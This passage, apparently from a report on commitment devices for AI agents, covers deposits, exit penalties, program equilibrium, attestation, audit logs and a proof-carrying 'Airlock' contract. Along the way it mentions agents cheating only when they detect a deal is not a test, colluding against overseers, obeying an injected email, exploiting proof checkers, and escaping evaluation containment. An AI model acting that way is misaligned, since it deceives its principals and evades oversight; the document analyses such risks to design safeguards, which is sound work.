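In all these experiments, reward is a number that the researchers can subtract from one program and add to another. A deployed agent has no such balance and may own nothing. Any charge falls on its principal, which works well enough if the principal has money at stake and controls the agent's instructions, but not if the principal has disappeared, has no money, or cannot be identified.

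Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a verified person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity could stay private unless somebody needed it for legal action. In 2025 they found that many online services already verify their users, though sometimes only under a pseudonym, and that nothing comparable existed for agents dealing directly with each other.

Without such a link, an agent that cheats can start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose reputation brings it business. It can serve its customers honestly, or take what they have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start over. If starting over is quick and cheap, losing its reputation adds little to t. A good reputation also makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more to a reputable agent.

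Something of value therefore has to be in place before the deal. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time or leave their pay in escrow until somebody has checked the work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds an underwriter that covers losses beyond the agent's own collateral, an idea borrowed from the construction industry, where an insurer guarantees that a contractor will finish the job. This coverage protects the victim better than it deters the agent, unless the underwriter charges careless or dishonest agents more.

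The companies that sell agents limit their own liability. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap it, with some exceptions, at twelve months of fees. A customer that pays 1,000 euros a year could lose far more than that if an agent deleted one of its databases.

Their own system has a subtler limit, because a single deposit backs an agent's promise to all of its users. In their example, the company deposits 1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and promises to pay 0.1 ether for each breach, so the deposit covers ten breaches. If copies of the agent break the promise in a hundred sessions at once, most of the victims have to wait for the company to add money. If the company walks away instead, it loses only its deposit, which comes to 0.01 ether per breach, a tenth of what it promised.

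### What the contract leaves out

Suppose B keeps its dataset and sends A a file of random numbers. If the contract requires only that B send a file, the device records that B has performed and charges nothing. q is zero for this breach, and no value of t can make up for that.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why most contracts are incomplete. The parties may not have thought of a situation, or may have found it too costly to write terms for it. They may have left out something that nobody could prove to an enforcer, such as data quality. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal something useful to the other side.

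*AI and the law* (2024) gives the example of a man buying a used van. More drafting now would save disputes later, but drafting costs money, so he stops before he has covered everything. Language models can draft terms for almost nothing, yet in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* they did not add clauses for contingencies such as spoiled ingredients unless the prompt encouraged it. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Prompting for such clauses produced more of them but did little to make the contracts more complete.

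Heavier charges for what the device can measure may do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs where only some tasks can be measured. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. In the dataset swap, a large charge for late delivery might lead B to send its data on time but skip checking it for errors, so a smaller charge could leave A better off.

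Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because courts and customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around one that stands in the way, knowing that breaking it would have consequences. Frydlinger and Hart, in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, suggest strengthening such norms by writing them into the contract as guiding principles, such as being fair-minded and acting with integrity.

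Software has trouble enforcing a principle like that. Hua and colleagues' system covers only objective rules, such as "never send money to account 183509", and not rules that need interpretation, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. Contracts in ordinary language can include these less objective rules, but then somebody has to interpret them.

### Paying to leave

Sometimes keeping a contract becomes a bad idea for reasons the parties did not foresee. Suppose that after A has sent its dataset, a third party offers B 5 points to keep B's dataset exclusive. If B cannot break the contract, it sends the data and gets 2. If it can break the contract by paying A 2 points, it ends with 3 + 5 − 2 = 6, and A still gets 2. Unbreakable enforcement would therefore leave B 4 points worse off and A no better off. A charge of 1.1 would be enough to deter ordinary cheating, but A would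 end with only 1.1 if B took the offer. A charge of 2 exactly covers A's loss, so B breaks the contract only when it gains more than A loses.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) makes a general case for letting agents pay to leave a contract. At the time, contracts between self-interested software agents were usually binding whatever happened later. A contract can include a clause for each future event, but people rarely know all the events that matter, and the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent may also lie about an event that only it can see. A levelled commitment contract instead sets a price at which each side may leave for any reason.

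In one example, a buyer needs a job done and a supplier can do it. Each may later get a better offer elsewhere, and every price in the possible range is equally likely.

| | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Later outside offer | pays 0 to 100 | earns 0 to 110 |
| Average result with no contract | pays 50 | earns 55 |
| Price of leaving the contract | 30 | 20 |
| Leaves if the outside offer is | below 22.5 | above 87 |
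| Average result with the contract | pays 45.8 | earns 61.7 |

The buyer and supplier cannot agree on a fully binding contract, because the buyer would pay at most 50 and the supplier would accept no less than 55. With the right to leave, both do better at a price of 52.5 than without a contract, because they can count on a deal and still take an unusually good offer if one comes.

The supplier, which has to decide first, must pay 20 to leave, so any outside offer above 72.5 would beat the contract price. It still holds out for 87, because the buyer might leave instead and would then owe the supplier 30. As a result, some contracts stay in force even though both sides would have been better off if one had left. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with paid exit can still match any fully binding contract as long as outside offers have limits, since the parties can set the price of leaving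 so high that nobody pays it.

Paid exit still needs enforcement. The buyer's 30 points have to be in escrow, or the buyer can leave without paying. In Sandholm and Lesser's model, the agents also decide whether to leave before anyone does the work. If B could take A's dataset and then leave for half a point, the exit clause would fail to stop B, just as the half-point deposit did earlier. The parents in the daycare study treated a fine as a price. The exit penalty in a levelled contract really is a price, so it has to be high enough to cover what the other side loses.

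Sandholm and Lesser recommend that agents negotiate the penalty for leaving each deal and let it rise over time, so that agents don't repeatedly leave and sign again. Mitsubishi used contracts with exit penalties in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. Without a trusted third party, each agent will want to announce its decision last, because if the other leaves, it can collect the penalty by claiming that it meant to stay. To prevent this, the agents can first exchange encrypted decisions and send the keys only after both messages have arrived.

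## How can one agent check that another is bound?

A deposit large enough to deter B helps A only if A knows the deposit exists. Suppose B may be bound to send its dataset if A sends its own, but will hold back if it is unbound. If A thinks B is bound with probability p, A gets 2p points on average by sending and 1 by holding back, so sending is better only if p is above one half. A can therefore send despite some doubt, but it needs better evidence than B's word, because an unbound B earns 3 points if it convinces A that it is bound.

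### Programs that read each other

The best evidence A could have is B's complete decision procedure. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) starts from an idea he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player gives a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other before choosing a move. His example is two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to each other.

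The program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself comes from this paper. Tennenholtz also proves that programs like this can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its score, which in the dataset swap is 1 point. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore cooperate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a fair deal. For example, the programs could sustain a deal in which A always sends and B sends 60% of the time, so that A averages 1.2 points and B 2.4.

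Two programs that each cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves can fail to cooperate because of trivial differences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that both will defect if one copy contains an extra comment, which doesn't affect what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program could instead run the other program and see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs of this kind, which are sturdier because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike. However, if each program simply runs the other, which runs the first again, both may run forever.

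### Programs that look for a proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DUPOC searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

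It is harder to see what two DUPOCs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither seems able to go first. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both programs would defect. In fact they cooperate, provided the length limit is generous enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. In outline, the argument goes like this:

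1. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then one can also prove that S has a proof, by checking it. Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates if it finds such a proof. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly the sentence S, so S is true.
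4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of S. So S has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch's 2016 paper proves a version for proofs of limited length.

If a program cooperates whenever it can easily verify that its opponent will, DUPOC cooperates with it, even if it is not a copy of DUPOC. But DUPOC defects against code too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if that code would have cooperated. Developers who expect their agents to meet DUPOCs therefore have a reason to write code that others can check.

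The default move greatly affects the outcome. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other even though their default is to cooperate, by the same argument with the moves exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the dataset swap, CUPOD would end with 0 and DUPOC with 3.

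Checking every possible proof in alphabetical order takes far too long in practice, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if both tried the right proof first, but their designers would have to set them up to do so.

All these results assume that the code A sees is the code B runs, and that B makes the move that the code outputs. A trusted shared computer can guarantee that it runs the code it was given. But if B runs its agent on its own machine, it can show A the code of a DUPOC and run a program that always defects, in which case A's proof would be valid but about the wrong program. On the second assumption, Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the one that carries out their moves.

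### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a model of partial transparency, in which each program receives only the probability of facing each possible program. It cooperates if the combined probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which is the program's caution level.

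They tested this with eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs resemble those of the dataset swap, except that mutual defection gives 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The researchers define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the available information removes. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

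With full transparency, the game has fully cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly at a threshold. When the information was about how the programs behave and the caution level was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 50%, the threshold was 14%, or 7% when the information was about how similar the programs' code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

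The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of programs, and some depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be. If the assumed answer is wrong, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. Lower caution also adds risk, because a DUPOC that acts on probabilities can be exploited by a program it mistook for a cooperative one. Greater transparency would also make it easier for agents to collude against the people who oversee them, which is the main worry of Duclaux and colleagues.

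One of their theorems matters more for checking commitments than any of these numbers. Suppose each agent can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other agent but makes a different move. Then what the agents see of each other's programs doesn't help them. With fixed choices of program, they can sustain only the outcomes they could sustain in the original game, which in the dataset swap means mutual defection. A may know which company built B's agent, which model it uses and most of its code, and still be no better off if the part it cannot see decides whether B sends.

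Testing has the same weakness. A could try B's agent on a thousand practice deals and see it keep its word every time, but if the agent can tell practice deals from real ones, B can have it cheat only in the real deals. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models can read code without constructing formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models predict what a program will do from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time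 with almost all names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

If 12% of the programs that A trusted were defectors, A would still average 1.76 points by sending, well above the 1 it gets by holding back. Newer models may also do better than o4-mini. But nobody wrote these programs to fool a reader, and B would have a strong incentive to write one that does.

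In another experiment, agents running on the Kimi K2 model wrote the programs themselves. Two agents each submitted a program to play a ten-round game, saw the other's program and the results, and then wrote a new one. They did this ten times in all. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

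Only the agents told to deceive regularly wrote feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. GPT-4o judged which programs contained feints, so the counts are approximate. Feints were not especially effective, since the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive lost only a few points to the others, and they often wrote defences against the opponent's previous program.

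In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, programs that inspected the opponent's code while playing were most common in the first round and became much rarer afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents found that they could do well with simple programs that respond to the other player's past moves. A track record seems to have replaced much of the checking, but it cannot do so in a single swap between strangers, who have no track record with each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also guaranteed that the code each agent saw was the code that ran.

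### When the check is sometimes wrong

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that a check that is right 99% of the time can be worth nothing. He studied games in which one player moves first and gains from the other seeing its move, and found that even slight noise in the observation removes the advantage.

A version of the dataset swap shows why. B first decides whether to bind itself to send if A sends. A then runs a check that returns "bound" or "unbound" and is wrong 1% of the time. With a perfect check, B binds itself, A sends, and each gets a payoff of 2.

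Now suppose the check is imperfect and A is certain that B will bind itself. If the check reads "unbound", A will treat this as an error and send anyway. But if A sends whatever the check reads, B does better by staying unbound and taking 3 points. So B binding itself for certain cannot be an equilibrium. If neither agent randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that B stays unbound, A holds back, and each gets 1 point.

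Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomised choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise and reach nearly the same outcome as with perfect observation. In the dataset swap, B would bind itself 99% of the time. A would always send after a reading of "bound" and would send about 49% of the time after a reading of "unbound". Half of the "unbound" readings would be wrong, so after one A would do equally well by sending or not sending. A would average 1.98 points and B 1.99.

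Other work partly supports this reply. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) had already shown that in almost all games of this type, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives small amounts of noise. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* (Bhaskar, 2005) found a class of exceptions, in which the payoff from a commitment depends on prices that other players set.

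Even when the good equilibrium exists, agents may not find it. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several ways players might learn or adapt. Only one always led to the outcome with commitment. The others could lead to the outcome without commitment, and typically did in the long run, even as the noise shrank towards zero.

A can avoid this problem by using a program that sends if and only if the check reads "bound" and that cannot be overridden. B then averages 1.99 if it binds itself and 1.02 if it doesn't, so it binds itself, and A also gets 1.99. This works only if B knows that A's program has no override, so B has to check A's program too.

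### When the strength of a commitment is hidden

Agent A may know that agent B has put something at stake without knowing how much. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in an economic model without AI. Its main example is a company that wants to borrow money.

The borrower announces an interest rate r, and an investor decides on an amount i to lend. The borrower gains 2i from the money and owes i plus interest of ri. If it refuses to pay, a court gives the investor the borrower's endowment, meaning the assets it owns. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, so an investor who is sure of repayment earns ri − i²/2, which is highest at i = r. The borrower is then left with

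2r − (r + r²) = r − r²

The borrower gets the most, 0.25, at a rate of 0.5. But it will repay only if it owes no more than it would lose in court, so to credibly offer a rate r it needs an endowment of at least r(1 + r). A rate of 0.5 requires an endowment of 0.75. A borrower with 0.39 can credibly offer at most 0.3, because 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39, and it gets 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21.

Suppose some borrowers are strong, with at least 0.75, and others are weak, with 0.39, and the investor cannot tell them apart. If the investor trusted anyone who offered a rate of 0.5, a weak borrower would make the same offer, borrow 0.5 and default. It would end with 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, far more than it could get honestly.

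An arrangement in which the investor tolerates some defaults can fail because strong borrowers can do better with a different offer. If 95% of borrowers are strong and all borrowers offer a rate of 0.5, the investor lends 0.425. Strong borrowers repay and get 0.2125, slightly better than 0.21, while weak ones default and get 0.46. But a strong borrower could offer a rate of 0.42 instead. An investor certain of repayment would lend 0.42, and the strong borrower would get 0.24. A weak borrower would never make this offer, because it doesn't pay the interest anyway and would only get a smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower, so strong borrowers would stop offering 0.5.

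Li proves that every arrangement in which some borrowers default is unstable in this way. In the end, every borrower offers 0.3 and gets 0.21. Strong borrowers would get 0.25 if the investor could see their endowment. Instead, the investor treats every borrower like the least committed ones, however rare those are.

The proof relies on the intuitive criterion, a standard assumption about how people interpret unexpected offers. It assumes they rule out anyone who would lose by making the offer, no matter what others believed, as long as someone else could gain from making it. The model also covers only a single deal, and earlier studies of long-term relationships, which Li discusses, found that hidden differences in commitment do affect the contract.

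If something similar holds for AI agents, a large private balance wouldn't help B until A could see it, and a smaller balance in public escrow would be worth more to B. Certificates would help only to the extent that they exclude the weakest agents. In Li's model, a borrower with a credit rating gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower with the same rating. Likewise, an agent certified as having "at least 1 point of collateral" would get the terms that suit an agent with 1 point, even if it had 10.

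### Hardware evidence of what is running

A public blockchain lets A inspect a deposit and the code that controls it. If B's commitment depends on software running on a private machine, A can identify that software through remote attestation, which relies on special hardware. When the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip. A checks the signature using the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. To make sure B is not reusing an old answer, A sends a fresh random number, which the processor includes in what it signs.

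Attestation works best for small programs that A can read and understand, such as one that controls a deposit or filters B's actions. With proof-carrying contracts, for example, A could confirm that B is running the agreed proof checker. A fingerprint only identifies the program B is running, so somebody still has to publish the code and show that it produces that fingerprint.

A has to trust the manufacturer to issue keys honestly and to design chips that keep them secret. Anyone who extracts a key can sign fingerprints for software that never ran. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors.

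A also depends on whoever hosts the machine. The host controls the power, the network and usually the storage, so it can stop an agent before the agent keeps a promise. Without extra safeguards, it can also restart the agent from an old copy of its data that has no record of the promise. Physical access also makes some attacks on the chip easier. If B hosts its own agent, the party that A is checking can do all of this. An independent cloud company would have less reason to, but A would then have to trust that company.

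Many agents use a language model that runs on a provider's servers. If B does, attestation of B's machine covers the software that sends requests to the model but not the model itself, unless the provider also offers attestation.

### Why the model's weights are not enough

Even if A could confirm exactly which model B uses, including its weights, A would not know what B will do, because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored memory, and on the messages it receives during the deal. B could run the same model as A with instructions to break any agreement that stops being profitable. B's principal could also change the instructions after A has checked them.

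A could not work out the agent's behaviour by reading the weights either. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe neural networks as millions of parameters that other agents cannot interpret. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem does not rule out verifying a single model with a limited input length, because such a model has finitely many possible inputs. But there are far too many to test them all, and testing only some leaves B room to cheat on the rest.

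Lin and colleagues suggest having agents express their strategies as ordinary source code, which language models can read at least approximately. To make a commitment this way, B's language model would write a program, and the program would then determine B's move. A could check a few hundred lines of code instead of billions of weights. This would not help if B's model could still change the program or act without it.

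### Records after the fact

If A cannot establish in advance what B will do, it may still be able to find out afterwards. An audit log records an agent's actions, such as each tool call with its time and result. A log can raise the chance of detecting a breach, and with it the expected penalty, but it does not stop the breach. The insurance system of Hua and colleagues works this way.

A log is less useful if B keeps the only copy, because B can delete an awkward entry before anyone asks to see it. A common safeguard is for B to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one and send A the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. If B later changes an old entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprints A holds. A needs to see the entries only if there is a dispute, and even then B could show them to an independent auditor instead when they contain private information.

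A tamper-evident log protects existing entries, but it cannot show that agent B recorded everything. Attestation can help by confirming that B runs logging software that records every action passing through it. But if B sells agent A's data from an account the software does not monitor, the log will be intact but will not include the sale.

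## What if an agent can act outside the system that binds it?

Suppose A and B have swapped datasets, each has 2 points, and each has promised not to resell the other's data. Reselling would earn an agent 1 point and lose the other agent 2, because the data loses value once more people have it. If neither resells, both keep 2. If only B resells, B has 3 and A has 0. If both resell, each ends with 1. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with reselling as defection.

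A contract takes 2 points from any agent that resells and gives them to the other agent, but its software monitors only each agent's registered account. The table shows B's options if A keeps its promise.

| What B does | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 2 | 2 |
| Resells from the registered account | 1 | 2 |
| Resells from another account | 3 | 0 |

B therefore sells from the other account. A can do the same, so both resell and end with 1 each, as they would without a contract. A larger charge makes no difference, because the device cannot impose it for a breach it cannot detect.

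The device's coverage is too narrow. An agent that can choose how to break its promise will choose the cheapest way, so the least protected route decides whether the contract works. Suppose the device catches a sale by route i with probability qᵢ, and using that route costs the agent cᵢ. A charge of t deters reselling only if, for every route,

qᵢ × t + cᵢ > 1

A device that perfectly monitors 99 of B's accounts but misses the hundredth won't deter B from a breach if B can use the hundredth without losing points. It would still catch most breaches by an agent that breaks promises carelessly. A designer can also make a route unprofitable instead of monitoring it. If B lost more than 1 point by opening a new account, B would have no reason to open one for this sale.

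Often neither agent alone can rule out actions outside the system that binds them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. An organisation that runs every agent can control the whole system. When several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, none of them can control the whole system, and on the open internet no central authority can. Neither A nor a third party can inspect B's other accounts unless a shared rule gives them the right to.

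### Copies, principals and flaws

A device can monitor every account held by the agent that signed a contract and still miss a breach by another agent. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. B's principal can have one instance sign the contract and receive A's data, then pass the data to a second instance that did not sign. The first instance keeps its deposit even though the second sells the data.

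One party can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. If an agreement limits each agent to 10 requests an hour, a principal with five identities can make 50. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) considered identity checks impractical because software agents are more prone to such attacks than people. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about linking agents to legal persons. A contract could then bind B's principal and every agent it runs, although the principal could still pass the data to someone else.

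The principal can also shut its agent down. This does no harm if the agent promised only not to do something, such as resell data, because a stopped agent cannot do it. But if A has already sent its dataset and B's principal stops B before B sends anything, B's side keeps 3 points and A has 0. Replacing the agent can break a promise to act or a promise to refrain, because the new agent may have the old one's data without its restrictions. The agents can at least protect the swap by placing both datasets in escrow before either receives anything, so that the swap no longer depends on B sending its dataset after it receives A's.

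The device may also contain a flaw, such as an error that lets an agent withdraw its collateral early. The more swaps the device protects, the more an agent can gain by finding a flaw. If finding one takes effort worth 500 points, nobody will look for one to gain 1 point from a single swap. But if the same code protects 1,000 swaps, a flaw could be worth 1,000 points, which is enough to justify the search.

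### A contract that checks every action

The proof-carrying contract that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026 is the strongest current design against these routes. Its gate, the Airlock, is the agent's only way to act on the outside world and also holds what the contract protects. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

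| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget | Never commit more than 2,000 euros, including fees |
| Passport | Send it only to the designated consulate |
| Hotels | Book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights, and a visa |
| Settlement | The agency receives 300 euros from escrow once its agent proves the goal |
| Refund | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

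The first three terms are clauses, which must hold at every moment. Before work starts, both sides use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the 300 euros. The two sides also choose a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt as the expert that rates hotels. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent cannot ask repeatedly until it gets a better one.

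The agency's agent then works as usual, except that it attaches a proof to every tool call. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved. If C(s) means that the clauses hold in state s, the agent must show that

C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could lead to

The proof has to work from every starting state that the agent cannot rule out, since some information may be hidden from it. For a booking of up to x euros, the budget part reduces to

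amount already committed + x ≤ 2,000

A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is valid. The agent has to find the proof, which is harder than checking it.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined agent that puts the agency's interests first. It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating and so no valid proof exists. After the expert gives Belvedere a 5, the agent turns to Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros. Later, the agent tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. It also rejects a request for payment while the visa is pending. Once the agent has all the bookings and the visa, it proves the goal and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The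 family does not have to approve this and cannot withhold the money.

The Airlock did not have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack. But if Belvedere had received a 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission, because the clauses do not require the agent to choose the best hotel.

Checking each call against the clauses leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed rule would. A limit of 600 euros a night would also protect the budget, but it would reject one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the three nights total only 1,900 euros.

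The agent never receives the passport's contents, so it can't pass them to a copy of itself. A replacement agent in the same Airlock faces the same checks. If the agency shuts its agent down, the Airlock refunds the family at the deadline, but the family still doesn't get its trip.

### What the proofs guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove four guarantees that hold for every agent, including a hostile one:

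- What the clauses are meant to protect stays protected from the moment the contract starts until it closes.
- Settlement begins only if the agent has reached the goal.
- The contract ends without settlement only if an agreed condition for ending it is met.
- If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

They do not prove that the agent will do the work, or that a payment service will complete a transfer.

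Protection at every moment is hard to achieve because the world changes while the agent is thinking. In another of their examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost 60 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour. Stopping them can add 30 euros to the bill, so the Airlock must begin to stop them by the time the bill reaches 970. If it checks every ten minutes, it must act on any bill above 960, because the bill could rise by 10 euros before the next check.

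The guarantees depend on seven conditions. Before signing, the parties are supposed to record who is responsible for each condition, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. The last column shows a plausible division of responsibility for the travel contract.

| Condition | What it requires | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |
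| Complete tool models | The description of each tool includes everything that could happen while it runs | The tool's developer and the service behind it |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records describe the world correctly | The tool's developer, the payment provider and the hotels |
| Sound checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's developer |
| Correct start and control | The contract starts only when the clauses hold, and the Airlock's own actions respect them | Whoever designs the contract's control software |
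| Correct execution | The Airlock makes exactly the call that the agent justified | The Airlock's provider and host |
| Adequacy | The clauses express what the parties want to protect | The family and the agency |

None of these conditions requires the agent to be honest, which is possible only because the agent is isolated. If the agent also knew the family's credit card number, it could spend money while the Airlock was carrying out an approved booking. The Airlock could allow for this by assuming that the agent might spend any amount at any time, but then it could not prove that any booking would stay within the budget, so it would reject them all. It is better to keep the card number from the agent.

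Isolation can fail in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted outside the environment meant to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

Even perfect isolation restrains only the agent. If the agency's staff had their own copy of the passport, they could send it to anyone. The agency could also interfere if it hosted the Airlock, since the refund depends on the machine continuing to run.

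Fidelity depends on outside companies as well as software. A merchant may charge the family before the Airlock receives any confirmation, so the Airlock records the limit of each payment before requesting it. For every payment, this gives

amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount recorded

Adding up the payments shows that the total charged cannot exceed the total recorded, which the clauses cap at 2,000 euros. The Airlock's software is responsible for enforcing that cap, but the payment provider is responsible for keeping charges within the recorded amounts. If the provider lets charges exceed their limits by 5%, the family could pay 2,100 euros unless the Airlock adds that margin to its records. Hotels raise a similar problem, because an authentic confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel decides whether to keep the room.

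A sound checker is useless if it checks the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have already exploited a weakness of this kind in another system for submitting proofs, which is one reason the Airlock writes the statement itself. The parties can also require several independent checkers to accept each proof, so that an error in one checker alone cannot let a false proof through.

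Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems by computer, but they have not evaluated how well the design works in practice. We do not yet know whether people can write contracts that express what they intend, given that contracts are usually incomplete, or whether agents can find proofs before the information behind them goes out of date. Nobody has compared the design's total burden with that of other safeguards either. Such a comparison would have to count completed jobs as well as breaches, because an Airlock that rejected every call would never allow a breach.

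The theorems also cover only one agent acting under one contract, so the guarantees do not yet extend to a swap in which A and B both act under the same contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave for a second paper the cases where agents share resources or hire subcontractors.

### What a blockchain can control

Smart contracts are widely used, but they control only what happens on their blockchain. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent deposits payment for a computation, and another submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed the work. The contract checks the proof and pays, so neither agent has to trust the other.

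This works because the contract can verify the result by itself. To verify a hotel booking, it would need an oracle, a service that puts outside information on the blockchain. A smart contract cannot look up the booking on the hotel's website, because all the computers that run a blockchain must get the same result from the same data.

Oracles can supply judgments as well as facts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an oracle can run an AI model off the blockchain and return the answer with evidence of how it was produced. Running the model on the blockchain could cost several orders of magnitude more than using a cloud service. With such an oracle, a smart contract could use an AI expert's hotel rating, much as the Airlock does.

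An oracle creates a new way to cheat. Suppose A and B have both sent their datasets, but an oracle falsely reports that A withheld data. The contract then takes 2 points from A and gives them to B, so B would pay up to 2 points for the false report. If 1,000 similar contracts rely on the same oracle, false reports could be worth 2,000 points, so the oracle's operator needs to stand to lose more than that by lying. Sun and colleagues describe a similar danger with intermediaries who vouch for how an agent works. These intermediaries can take bribes without risk if no single agent can prove that they lied.

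### What traders did with transaction order

Sun and colleagues argued that blockchains show how commitment devices hold up under pressure, because trading programs on them compete for millions or even billions of dollars. They found that a device's operators can profit without breaking any commitment it enforces, by choosing the order in which transactions take effect. This profit is called maximal extractable value.

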